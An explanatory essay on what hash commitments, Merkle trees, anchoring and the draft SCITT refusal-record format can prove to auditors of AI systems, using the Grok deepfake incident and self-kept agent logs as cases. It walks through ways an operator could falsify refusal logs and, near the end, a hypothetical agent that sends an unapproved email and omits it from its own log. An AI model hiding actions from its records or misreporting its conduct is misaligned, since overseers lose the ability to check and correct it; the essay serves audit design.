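# What hash commitments of AI inputs and outputs can and cannot prove to an outside auditor

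## What a hash commitment is and what auditors ask of it

A hash commitment is a short string computed from a piece of data. Someone can publish the string without revealing the data, then use it later to prove what the data was. Cryptographers have used commitments for decades in sealed bids and dated claims of discovery, and engineers now build them into records of what AI systems receive, produce and refuse.

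Suppose a company that runs a chat service tells the public that its system refuses requests for help with nerve agents, and that it keeps a faithful record of every refusal. An outside auditor wants to check both claims without taking the word of the company, called the operator here. Handing over every conversation would expose users' medical worries and their employers' secrets, but without any records the auditor has only the operator's public statements. With hash commitments, the operator publishes a fingerprint of every prompt, output and control decision (a recorded choice to allow, refuse, block or approve a request), keeps the contents private, and shows the auditor only the few records the auditor asks for. If the operator has changed one of those records since publishing its fingerprint, the record no longer matches the fingerprint.

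### Hash, salt and commitment

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length and returns an output of fixed length. For SHA-256, a widely used member of the SHA-2 family, the output is 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always produces the same output, but changing a single comma produces one that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from its output, or to find two inputs with the same output (a collision). Collisions must exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but a brute-force search for one needs roughly 2^128 attempts, which would take about 10^22 years at a billion attempts a second.

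A commitment hashes the data together with a salt, a random value that the operator draws afresh for each record:

c = H(salt, data)

The operator publishes c and keeps the salt and the data. To open the commitment, it gives both to the auditor, who hashes them and compares the result with c. The scheme is useful because of two properties:

- **Binding:** the operator cannot open c to any other data. The operator is the attacker here, and it also chooses the data, so it could prepare two versions of a conversation in advance if it could find two with the same hash. Binding therefore rests on the difficulty of finding collisions.
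- **Hiding:** a person who holds only c learns nothing about the data. This protects users against everyone who reads the published values, and it depends on the salt.

Binding can also fail through careless formatting. If the operator simply joins the prompt and the output before hashing them, it can later claim that the last sentence of the prompt was the first sentence of the output, and the hash will still match. To prevent this, the encoding has to mark where each field ends. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising the actions of AI agents, hashes canonical JSON, a text format with labelled fields and only one permitted way of writing each record.

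### Guessing the contents of an unsalted hash

Without a salt, an attacker can guess the input, hash the guess and look for a match, without having to reverse the hash function. For illustration, an attacker who can compute a billion hashes a second could test a billion plausible short prompts in one second. Control decisions are even easier to recover. If the log contains unsalted hashes of "allow" and "refuse", an attacker can read every decision in it by hashing those two words.

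A salt defeats this attack because the attacker must guess the salt too. *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers* (Valsorda, 2026) recommends 32 random bytes for random identifiers, and a salt of that length has 2^256 possible values. The operator must keep the salt secret until it opens the commitment, because an attacker who can read the salt beside the hash can test a billion prompts as quickly as before. The operator must also use a new salt for every record. If the whole log shares one salt, identical prompts produce identical commitments, and the first opening reveals the salt, which lets the auditor test guesses against every other record.

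At the end of November 2026, Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers briefed on an unreleased Anthropic paper, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono then recovered the title with the help of two AI models, Gemini and Fable, essentially by trying every plausible wording. The cryptographer Gagliardoni (2026), in *The Anthropic "Breakthrough" Cryptanalytic Nothingburger*, says this took a few minutes and blames the elementary mistake of publishing an unsalted hash of a low-entropy secret, meaning one with few likely values.

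The title was sixteen words of specialist vocabulary, but length alone had not protected it. Protection depends on how predictable a text is, and language models are good at predicting text. An operator that thinks its users' prompts are too long to guess is probably wrong to rely on length. The commitment is also binding only for the exact wording. Anthropic changed the title before release, so Hoskinson's hash matches the old wording and proves only that he had that wording on the day he posted it.

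### Hash chains

Separate commitments still leave the operator free to drop one from the list or slip one in. The simplest remedy is a hash chain, in which each link covers the link before it:

L_i = H(L_(i−1), record_i)

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, keeps such a chain of decisions to accept an action, reject it or send it for approval. Each link covers the decision, its position in the sequence and a digest of the evidence for it. Changing an early record changes every later link.

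That protects the auditor only if someone other than the operator holds one of the later links. Suppose the chain has 1,000 entries and the operator wants to alter entry 600. It can edit the entry and recompute 401 links in less than a microsecond at the speed assumed above. The new chain is valid, so it passes every internal check. Removing entries from the end is even easier. If the operator deletes the last 50, the remaining chain is identical to the chain as it stood at entry 950, and nothing in it shows that later entries existed.

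*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own software, which screens AI-written plans for editing genomes and logs whether it allowed, flagged or refused each one. In the released version, the same administrators control both the log and the program that verifies it. The chain therefore exposes accidental damage and tampering by outsiders, but an administrator can rewrite it unnoticed. The verifier can check the log against a copy of the latest digest and a count of the entries, both kept elsewhere. Without these, it cannot detect that entries have been removed from the end of the log. The software also supports chaining under a secret key, which helps against an intruder who can write to the storage but lacks the key. It does not help an auditor who suspects the operator, because the operator has the key.

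### Merkle trees

Chains are also slow to check, because an auditor who wants to connect the first of a million records to the latest link has to recompute every link in between. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes with a single value at the top, cuts that work to a small number of steps. The construction below follows the rules in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling. The rules were written for public logs of website certificates, but the paper notes that they would work for any kind of data.

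Suppose the chat service has handled two requests and logged four salted commitments: c0 for the first user's prompt, c1 for the model's answer, c2 for the second user's prompt and c3 for the refusal that the second user received. The operator first hashes each entry to make a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

```
              R4 = H(1, AB, CD)
             /                 \
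     AB = H(1, A, B)     CD = H(1, C, D)
       /       \           /       \
      A         B         C         D
   H(0,c0)   H(0,c1)   H(0,c2)   H(0,c3)
```

The top value, R4, is the root, and it commits the operator to all four entries and their order. The leading 0 or 1 marks whether a hash comes from an entry or from two hashes lower down. Without that mark, the operator could join A and B and pass the result off as an entry.

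Now the auditor, who already holds R4, asks to see the second user's prompt. The operator supplies the prompt, its salt and an inclusion proof, which consists of two hashes, D and AB. The auditor then works upwards:

1. Hash the salt and the prompt to get c2, and hash that to get the leaf C.
2. Combine C with D from the proof to get CD.
3. Combine AB from the proof with CD to get a root, and compare it with R4.

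If the two roots match, that exact prompt was in the log when the operator computed R4. The auditor learns nothing about the other three records. D is derived from the refusal, but the salt inside c3 prevents the auditor from recovering the refusal from D. If the operator had hashed the bare word "refuse", opening the prompt would also have revealed the decision next to it. The proof grows very slowly with the log, and for a million entries it takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

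Next, a third user writes in, and the operator adds a fifth entry with leaf E. The rule for uneven trees puts the largest possible power of two on the left, here four, so the old tree stays whole and the new root is

R5 = H(1, R4, E)

To let the auditor check that the first four entries are unchanged after the update, the operator provides a consistency proof, which here is the single hash E. The auditor hashes the R4 on file together with E and compares the result with R5. If the operator had altered or removed any of the first four entries, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to R4, and no value of E would produce R5 without a hash collision.

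Some updates need a longer proof. When a log grows from three entries to seven, the old root does not appear in the new tree, so the auditor has to rebuild it as well as the new root. Laurie and colleagues work through this case, and their proof has four hashes. For a log of n entries, the proof has at most log2(n), rounded up, plus one hashes.

Hicks (2023) points out in *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency systems, that a tree ordered by arrival gives short proofs that entries have only been added to the log. Looking up a particular item, however, takes a proof that grows in proportion to the log, so an auditor who wants to know whether the log holds anything about a given user's request may have to search all of it. Sorting the tree's entries by name shortens the lookup proof but lengthens the proof that entries have only been added.

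### Anchoring

All these checks work only if the auditor has a root that the operator cannot later withdraw. The operator can provide one by anchoring, which means giving the root and the number of entries to an independent party that keeps them and records the date.

Suppose the chat service does this every hour on the hour. A conversation at 10:05 goes into the log at once, but until 11:00 the operator can still alter or delete it and compute a new root. After 11:00, any such change would conflict with the outside copy. *AuthGuard-R* ties the interval between anchors to the level of risk, with an anchor after every privileged action in dangerous settings and one per mission in a simulator. An hour seems long for a chat service, where a harmful answer can spread within minutes and the operator would have the rest of the hour to replace it in the log.

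It also matters who holds the anchor. *aiAuthZ* suggests either a storage bucket locked against changes or a transparency log, which is an append-only log whose roots are public. A bucket in the operator's own cloud account seems much weaker than a transparency log. Even with a public log, an operator might show one root to the auditor and another to everyone else. This is called a split view, and it is also a known problem for website certificate logs.

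Operators usually sign their roots, and the security of signatures is now less certain than that of hashes. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms but said that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, were unaffected. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a faster move to those standards. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) thinks the NSA's list of algorithms to look out for suggests that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than people had thought.

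The algorithms on that list are used for signatures and key agreement, not hashing, and Valsorda advised in October that SHA-2 is still fine. So binding appears safe for now. A root signed with one of the suspect curves is weaker evidence, because an outsider might forge the operator's signature, and an operator caught in a lie might claim that this had happened. The operator can avoid the problem by using a newer signature scheme such as ML-DSA, which Valsorda recommends, or by sending the root directly to an anchor holder who can testify to its value and date.

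### The questions an auditor asks

An auditor of the chat service would want answers to six questions.

- Did this record exist by this date?
- Has anyone changed it since?
- Is any record missing?
- Is the record true?
- Did the output come from the model the operator declares?
- Was the conduct acceptable?

By itself, an anchored commitment lets an auditor check only that a record existed by a given time and whether it has changed since. An anchor at 11:00 proves that the record existed by 11:00, but the operator could have written it a year earlier or invented it at 10:59.

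The operator must also still be able and willing to open the record. *aiAuthZ* erases the contents of old records to respect users' rights to deletion, and keeps the chain verifiable by hashing digests of the contents instead. An auditor who arrives after the retention period can confirm that the system refused something on a given day but can no longer read what it refused. A hash commitment also can't force the operator to open a record, so a duty to do so has to come from a contract or a law.

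Hash commitments let an auditor check integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the recorded entries since the operator committed to them. They do not establish completeness, meaning that every event that should have produced an entry did so. If two chat services have identical logs, but one also answered a question about nerve agents and never recorded it, their roots are the same and every proof passes for both. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short formal proof that signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the digests cannot support a claim of good behaviour when the audited party chooses which entries to submit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines Merkle proofs with outside anchoring, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. To find an omission, the auditor needs something more, such as an independent record of the same events or a gateway that no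 request can bypass.

Under the formal argument, one authentic record of a forbidden action, checked against a full list of what the operator had permitted, is enough to refute a claim of good behaviour. An auditor can therefore use a log kept by the operator to prove a violation, even though the log cannot prove that the operator behaved well.

A hash commitment also cannot prove that a record is true. An operator can commit to a record of a refusal that never happened, and the hash will bind it to that record just as it would to a true one. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that checks the work of AI agents and enters each verdict in a hash-chained ledger. The paper says its guarantee is that a verdict exists, "not that the verdict was deserved". It also describes checks that look strict but test a value supplied by the party being judged, and an audit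 of the paper's own release found three of them. An operator's log of its own refusals has the same defect unless the auditor can compare it with a source the operator does not control.

A hash also doesn't show where a text came from. If a cheaper model and the declared one produce the same sentence, hashing it with the same salt gives the same commitment. The operator can also commit to the cheaper model's answer under the declared model's name. One way to tie an output to a particular model is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

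Judging whether the conduct was acceptable requires a standard and somebody with the time and authority to apply it, because even an unaltered, complete and true record can describe a bad decision. Hicks doubts that openness brings accountability by itself, and cites research by Ferry and Eckersley on English local authorities, where accountability weakened after a duty to publish datasets replaced formal audits.

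## Recording refusals: the draft standard that followed the Grok incident

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok was posting the results publicly. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January about reports of undressed adults and sexualised children, and opened a formal investigation a week later. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) quotes the public defence that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal". X had announced new curbs by 15 January, but reports that morning suggested users in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear.

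Outsiders could estimate how many sexualised images Grok had posted. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million posts, or 41 percent, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the figure at just over three million, or 65 percent, including images of men and children. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly over 11 days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

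Nobody outside the company could count the refusals. A refused request produces no post, so the same 4.6 million images could have come from a system that refused almost nothing or from one that refused ten million other requests. Both counts also left out images that users generated privately.

Nine reporters sent Grok prompts for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), after X had announced the curbs. In Reuters' results, as reported by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. Rival systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. The test proves that Grok's safeguards failed on those prompts on those days, but it can't show how often they worked for other users, or whether they had worked at all in early January.

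Ofcom has more power than a newspaper, but it has also had to gather its evidence after the event. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists a "behavioural audit" that Ofcom planned for February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. It also notes that Ofcom decided xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, so Grok's maker is not the company under investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet reached a finding. Independent researchers have had less success. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blocked work on such images by the research organisation AlgorithmWatch.

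Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, cites the Grok incident as the reason for a common format in which AI companies would record every refusal. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The current version, 04, is dated 24 October 2026 and expires in April 2027. No IETF working group has adopted the draft, and Kamimura intends it to be informational, so no one would have to follow it even if it were published.

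### Signed statements and receipts

SCITT stands for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. The IETF published its architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943, and this document, unlike the refusal draft, has the IETF's approval as a proposed standard. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it mainly for software. A supplier might state that a program has passed a security scan, for example, and its customers want to be sure that the supplier cannot quietly withdraw the statement later. The procedure has four steps:

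1. The issuer, which here would be the AI operator, writes a statement and signs it. If the content is too sensitive to send out, the issuer can sign a hash of it instead.
2. A transparency service, the party that runs the log, checks the signature and applies its registration policy, a published set of conditions for entry.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is an inclusion proof with the service's signature on it.
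4. Anyone who has the statement, the receipt and the service's public key can check them without contacting the service.

The aim is to hold issuers to what they have said, so that they do "not hide or shred the evidence when it becomes inconvenient later". Birkholz and colleagues say this does not make issuers honest. An issuer can register a false statement, and registration proves only that the issuer produced it. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. The proposed remedy for withholding is for customers to reject any statement without a receipt.

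That remedy suits software, because a customer can decline to install a program whose paperwork is incomplete. It is much less useful for a chatbot, because someone who asks Grok for a picture receives it whether or not anyone has registered a record, and has no reason to reject it for lack of a receipt.

### One attempt, one outcome

Kamimura's format has four kinds of record, and each one becomes a signed statement in the log:

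- **ATTEMPT:** the operator received a request. The record must contain a time, an identifier, the type of input and a hash of the prompt. It may also name the model and the content policy.
- **DENY:** the operator refused the request. The record may give a category of harm, a risk score and a reason.
- **GENERATE:** the operator produced the content. The record may include a hash of the output.
- **ERROR:** the system failed, so there was neither a refusal nor an output.

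Every DENY, GENERATE or ERROR record must include the identifier of its ATTEMPT. In the draft's worked example, a user submits a text prompt with an image. One second later, the system records a denial in the category of non-consensual intimate imagery, with a risk score of 0.94.

The operator must create the ATTEMPT before any safety check begins. Otherwise, it could see the result before deciding whether to record the request at all. An auditor would find it hard to confirm this order because the operator writes the timestamps. If the operator sends its records to the log once a day, the attempt and the outcome arrive together, and the auditor has only the operator's word for which came first. The auditor has better evidence if the operator obtains a receipt for the ATTEMPT before running the check, but the draft does not require this.

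The draft also forbids the operator to store the original prompt, so that the log does not become a collection of harmful material. Read literally, this rule also prevents the operator from opening its own commitments. An auditor who sees 38,000 denials could not find out what the users had asked for, and so could not tell whether the system had refused requests for deepfakes or for something harmless. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* (Kamimura, 2026), the first version of the draft, banned readable prompts only from the signed statements. That rule seems better for auditing, because it left the operator free to keep the prompts somewhere else.

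### Testing the balance rule

From these records Kamimura derives what the draft calls a completeness invariant. Every registered attempt must have exactly one outcome, so over any finished period:

attempts = denials + generations + errors

Suppose an image service records a million attempts in a month. It refuses 38,000, fulfils 955,000 and loses 7,000 to system failures, so the outcomes add up to the number of attempts. The table shows how four kinds of tampering with the log by the operator affect these totals.

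| What the operator does | Attempts | Denials | Generations | Errors | Balances? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 38,000 | 955,000 | 7,000 | Yes |
| Deletes 500 generation records | 1,000,000 | 38,000 | 954,500 | 7,000 | No |
| Deletes 500 generation records and their attempts | 999,500 | 38,000 | 954,500 | 7,000 | Yes |
| Relabels 2,000 generations as denials | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 953,000 | 7,000 | Yes |
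| Adds 10,000 invented requests and denials | 1,010,000 | 48,000 | 955,000 | 7,000 | Yes |

The rule exposes an operator that deletes outcomes but forgets to delete the matching attempts, because 500 attempts are left without an outcome. The auditor has to match identifiers as well as compare totals, because the totals would still agree if one attempt had both a denial and a generation while another had no outcome.

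Even an attempt with no recorded outcome is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because the request may still be in progress or waiting for a human reviewer. Kamimura allows such delays and asks only that operators document how long they expect them to last. An operator that wanted to hide how it handled certain requests could leave them "under review" for months.

Deleting an attempt together with its outcome defeats the rule, as Kamimura acknowledges. To catch this, the auditor needs a root anchored before the deletion. The honest log has two million entries, one for each attempt and one for each outcome. If 500 pairs were deleted, the remaining 1,999,000 entries would match neither that root nor the count lodged with it.

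Kamimura suggests registering records daily for voluntary schemes, within minutes where the law requires record-keeping, and within seconds for the highest assurance. A daily schedule would give an operator up to 24 hours to see which images were causing trouble and drop those pairs.

Relabelling is harder to catch. An auditor can detect labels changed after anchoring because the root no longer matches. But if the operator's software writes DENY when it delivers the image, the record is false from the start, and every signature, receipt and root will still pass verification.

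A user who kept the image could show that the DENY record was false. The user would hash the prompt, find the ATTEMPT with that hash, follow its identifier to the DENY record, and produce the image that the operator supposedly refused to make. The user would need the exact wording of the prompt and proof that the image came from this operator. Proving the source would have been easy in the Grok case, since Grok posted the images from its own account. If the image came from a private chat, the operator could say that the user had made it with another system.

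A hash of the output would help settle such disputes, but it is optional in a GENERATE record. Without it, the operator has committed only to having produced something. If a regulator asked to see the output for a given attempt, the operator could hand over a harmless landscape and nothing in the log would contradict it. If the operator records the hash, anyone with an exact copy of the image can check it against the log. An image that a platform has resized or recompressed will no longer match, so the operator would have to hash the version that users receive.

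The invented denials in the last row raise the refusal rate from 3.8 to about 4.8 percent, and they may be the hardest to expose because there is no real user to complain. The operator could produce them without forging any records, by sending its own system 10,000 prompts that the filter was certain to block. Refusal rates from such a log are therefore poor evidence of safety unless an auditor can establish who sent the requests.

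### What the draft concedes

Kamimura acknowledges most of these limits. If an AI system bypasses the log entirely, nobody can detect this from the log alone, as the formal proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also implies. Kamimura suggests trusted hardware as a possible outside remedy, but adds that it would not by itself prove that the operator had logged every request.

Under the draft, the log service is not to enforce the balance rule, and auditors check it instead, because a service cannot reject an attempt for lacking an outcome when the outcome may be days away. The draft also gives no protection if the operator and the log service collude. They could remove pairs before anyone else saw the root, or show different logs to different people (the split-view problem). Kamimura suggests registering with several services and comparing their roots, but the draft does not require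 the service to be independent of the operator.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an April draft about agents that make payments or sign contracts, is stricter on both points. The log service must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. It must also check that each record continues the operator's hash chain before admitting it, so if an operator withholds record 600, the service will reject record 601. The draft also makes the hash of the output compulsory. These rules would fix several weaknesses in the refusal draft, but if the operator never numbers an action, the sequence will still have no gap. Like the refusal draft, Emirdag's draft provides evidence of what the operator recorded, not of whether the action was correct or legal.

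Privacy is another weak point. According to revision notes in the file of the first version, Kamimura removed a requirement to salt the hashes because salting adds complexity and because outsiders should be able to verify a record without being told the salt. Without salts, the user with the image can look up the prompt without the operator's cooperation, but anyone who can read the log can also test guesses at the prompts. In the current draft's sample record, the prompt hash begins 7f83b165, as does the SHA-256 hash of "Hello World!". The image hash begins like the hash of "test", and the user hash begins like the hash of an empty string. These are placeholders, but a reader can identify all three from memory or with a search engine, which would be impossible if they included secret salts.

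Kamimura proposes access controls, query rate limits and limited retention instead of salts. These make the hashes harder to collect, but they do not hinder someone who already has a copy of the log, such as an employee of the log service. A later section explains how to keep a salt secret from the public and still let a chosen auditor check a field.

### From "prevents" to "makes detectable"

Kamimura's claims became more modest during 2026, while the mechanism hardly changed. The revision notes in the first version, dated 10 January, record that "Verifiable Refusal Record" had replaced the term "Negative Proof". A negative proof would have to show that the system did not generate the content, which no log can do. A refusal record consists of an ATTEMPT, a DENY and their receipts, and it shows that the operator logged a refusal.

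At the end of January, Kamimura's version 02 still stated that creating the ATTEMPT before the safety check "prevents selective logging". Version 04 says instead that this requirement makes selective logging "detectable among registered ATTEMPTs", and that it does not reveal requests for which the operator registered no attempt. Even the new wording slightly overstates what an auditor can detect. An operator that logs only its safe requests registers no attempts for the others, so the auditor has no evidence of the omission. The auditor can only detect an operator that logs an attempt and then withholds the outcome.

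Kamimura also removed several uses of the word "guarantees" and added the warning about deleting attempts together with their outcomes. According to the change log, the revised passages claim "neither prevention, guarantees, nor regulatory compliance". The list of fields and the balance rule stayed the same, so a record valid under version 03 is also valid under version 04. A reader of the January wording would have expected more from the same scheme than a reader of the October wording.

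Version 04 also has a new section on implementation. Kamimura knows of no implementation outside the VeritasChain Standards Organization, the body through which Kamimura publishes the draft. The organization has released a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records in any proceeding. So nobody yet knows from practice how operators would fill in the optional fields or whether a court would give the records any weight.

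### Recording a refusal and enforcing it

Writing a DENY record and blocking an image are separate steps in the software. A system can write the record and still send the image, because of a bug or by design. It can also block the image without writing the record. To enforce a refusal, the operator must build the system so that no output can leave until the filter allows it. Ofcom is investigating whether X took adequate steps to protect people from illegal images, and a well-kept list of refusals would help to answer only a small part of that question.

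A delay between acting and recording can also lose records when nobody is cheating. Suppose the filter allows a request and the system sends the image while the record is still in memory, waiting to be written to disk. If the power then fails, the user has the image but the record is lost. If the ATTEMPT had already reached the disk, the auditor will at least find an attempt without an outcome. If both records were still in memory, both are lost and the totals balance, just as they do when an operator deliberately deletes a pair. An operator that did delete records could blame a crash, and the auditor would struggle to prove otherwise.

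Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype to deal with this interval. When a request arrives, the software applies a fixed policy, gives the decision the next number in a sequence, writes a record and returns a signed receipt to the program that made the request. The receipt identifies the request and the record, and states whether the record is durable, meaning that the computer has confirmed writing it to permanent storage. The operator chooses between two ways of working:

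- **Buffered:** the software returns the receipt at once and marks it "durable=false". A crash may erase the record.
- **Synchronised:** the software waits for the storage to confirm the write, and only then returns a receipt marked "durable=true".

If a write fails, the software stops, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbers. When it restarts, it discards a half-written final record, but it does not open a log if a complete record is damaged or a number is missing.

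Waiting for the disk makes recording much slower. On an Apple M4 Pro with four worker threads, Beshane measured 27,193 requests a second in buffered mode and about 242 in synchronised mode. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Adding threads did not help, because the records have to be written in a single order and the extra threads queued. At these speeds, the million requests in the example above would take 37 seconds in buffered mode and 69 minutes in synchronised mode. But a crash that wiped out one second of buffered records could erase about 27,000 decisions.

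The slower speed seems adequate for image generation. Grok produced 4.6 million public images over 11 days, an average of about five a second. Even with two records for each request, Beshane's single machine could have handled over twenty times that rate, although private images, refusals and peaks in demand would use up some of the spare capacity. The 16-millisecond delay is also negligible, since an image usually takes seconds to make. A large text service with thousands of requests a second would need many such machines and would have to reconcile their separate sequences.

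Users can also keep Beshane's receipt, whereas the refusal draft tells operators to store the log service's receipts but does not tell them to give users anything. A user who has kept a signed decision receipt can challenge the operator to produce the matching record and prove that it is in the log, which the operator cannot do if it has deleted the pair. The receipt is useful even without an anchored root, because it carries the operator's signature on the missing decision.

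The prototype still records decisions without enforcing them. Beshane excludes requests that bypass the guarded route, signers who keep two versions of the history, and administrators who replace the code, keys and logs together. A receipt also doesn't prove that the policy ran. The model's server could combine recording and enforcement by rejecting any request without a durable "allow" receipt, so that no image would be generated without a record. But the operator also controls that server, so an auditor would need some assurance that the check was still in place.

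### The case for a fixed account

There is still a good argument for refusal logs. A company under investigation normally gives its account after learning what the investigators have found, so it can fit the account to the evidence. If the log is recorded and anchored promptly, the company has to commit itself first. It must label each request before it knows which users kept their images, which employees will talk to the press and which records a court will order it to disclose. Any of these can later contradict the log, and a false record is then evidence of deception, in addition to any harm the image did.

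Kamimura's first version lists situations in which this might help. A regulator could ask for the records from a given week and check them for missing outcomes. Investigators could find out whether the system had logged a refusal of a particular request. A company accused of producing an image could show a refusal dated before the accusation. This would be a weak defence, because the user might have obtained the image on a second try or through an unlogged route.

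Even an honest log of Grok's activity would not have shown how many of its images were sexual, the figure that mattered most in January. The draft provides a field for the category of harm in DENY records but not in GENERATE records, and it records prompts only as hashes. An auditor would have seen millions of generations and would still have had to look at the images to estimate how many were sexual, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did.

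The log would have been more useful alongside test prompts. Reuters' reporters had an independent record of their 98 requests and the 74 sexualised images they received. With their prompts and a log from the same days, an auditor could have checked that the log contained all 98 attempts and a GENERATE record for each of the 74 images.

Suppose the operator had relabelled a random tenth of its sexualised generations as denials. The chance that none of the 74 was among them is 0.9^74, or about 1 in 2,400, so a few dozen prompts from nine people would almost certainly have exposed false labelling spread over thousands of records. The operator could avoid detection only by recognising the reporters' accounts and treating them differently. A regulator using this method would therefore have to make its test accounts look like everyone else's.

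## Logs that AI agents keep of themselves

The reporters who tested Grok had their own copies of the prompts and images and could have compared them with any log the operator produced. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by sending emails, editing files or running programs, often works without anyone else having a copy of its inputs and outputs. The software that runs the agent also writes the record of what it did, and that record may be the only evidence in a dispute.

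A log that an AI agent keeps of itself is poor evidence that the agent never did something forbidden. A short argument proves this, and recent experiments on real agent software show how much an auditor can miss.

### Turning a promise into a testable claim

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't test that claim because it doesn't specify a period, define approval or identify any records.

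The remedy is to settle four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The firm's promise then becomes a claim that whenever the agent emailed an attachment to an outside address in March 2026, the email complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the agent sent the email.

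This claim is narrower than the promise. One approval can cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. The policy also doesn't cover emails without attachments, so an agent could paste a confidential memo into the body of such an email without violating the policy.

The auditor receives three records. The agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log of what it sent. The authorisation server keeps a log of grants. The mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, logs each delivery and computes the hash of each attachment. The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts:

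- **Supported:** independent evidence shows that the records cover every email in scope, and every one of them met the policy.
- **Contradicted:** the records prove that at least one email in scope broke the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records prove neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

### Two histories with the same log

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log. It lists two emails, a and b, and both had valid grants. The proof that this log cannot support the claim has four steps:

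1. In an honest history, the agent sent a and b and nothing else, so the claim is true.
2. In a dishonest history, the agent also sent c without a grant and left it out of the log, so the claim is false.
3. The log is identical in both histories, so any fixed rule for reading it gives the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the dishonest history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the honest one. A sound rule, meaning one that never returns a wrong verdict, therefore has to return "undecidable".

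The argument applies equally to a log with a million entries. An auditor may still believe the firm, but mainly because of its reputation. The balance rule for refusals fails for the same reason if an operator never logs the attempt.

Signatures don't help, because the agent signs the same two entries in both histories, and the hash chain has the same two links. If the firm lodges the latest link with an outside party every minute, that party also holds the same value in both histories. None of these measures reveals that c is missing, because they protect existing entries and c was never entered in the log.

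If the agent had logged c and somebody deleted it after the firm anchored the log, the anchor would expose this failure of integrity. Leaving c out from the start is a failure of completeness, which the anchor can't reveal. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating harm done by groups of agents, describes the record in such cases as "produced by the suspects".

A line in the agent's log also can't prove on its own that a person approved email a, because the software could have written the line without any approval. The auditor needs a record of the approval from a system that the agent doesn't control.

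### How one email can refute the claim

Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. Suppose the gateway's log shows that this agent sent c, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it. Every history that fits those two records includes an unapproved email, so the claim is false no matter how many other records are missing.

The auditor needs both the delivery log and the log of grants, because the delivery log alone proves only that the email went out. The log of grants also has to be complete for the period, because otherwise the grant that seems to be absent could be in the missing part.

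*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies these rules to four emails.

Email tx-19 met the policy. The agent logged it at 10:02:14 on 4 March and cited a grant. The server's log shows that a user had approved that grant three seconds earlier, for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway delivered the email one second after the agent's entry and computed a matching hash. To verify the claim about all of March, an auditor would still have to match every other delivery in the same way.

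Email tx-23 contradicts the claim about March. In it, the agent sent a document to an outside press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains the user's confirmation in the chat window but no reference to a grant, and the server's log, if complete, shows there was none. The user may well have clicked "yes" deliberately, but the policy requires an approved grant, and the software under audit wrote the record of the click. One such email is enough to contradict the claim even if ten thousand others that month complied, so the verdict does not tell the auditor whether the firm is generally careless or failed once.

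**Email tx-31 is undecidable.** The agent's entry lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The lost log might have contained the grant, so the auditor cannot report a violation. The auditor reports the loss as a separate failure. This is fair to an honest firm, but a dishonest firm could hide a violation by deliberately losing the log, unless someone penalises the loss.

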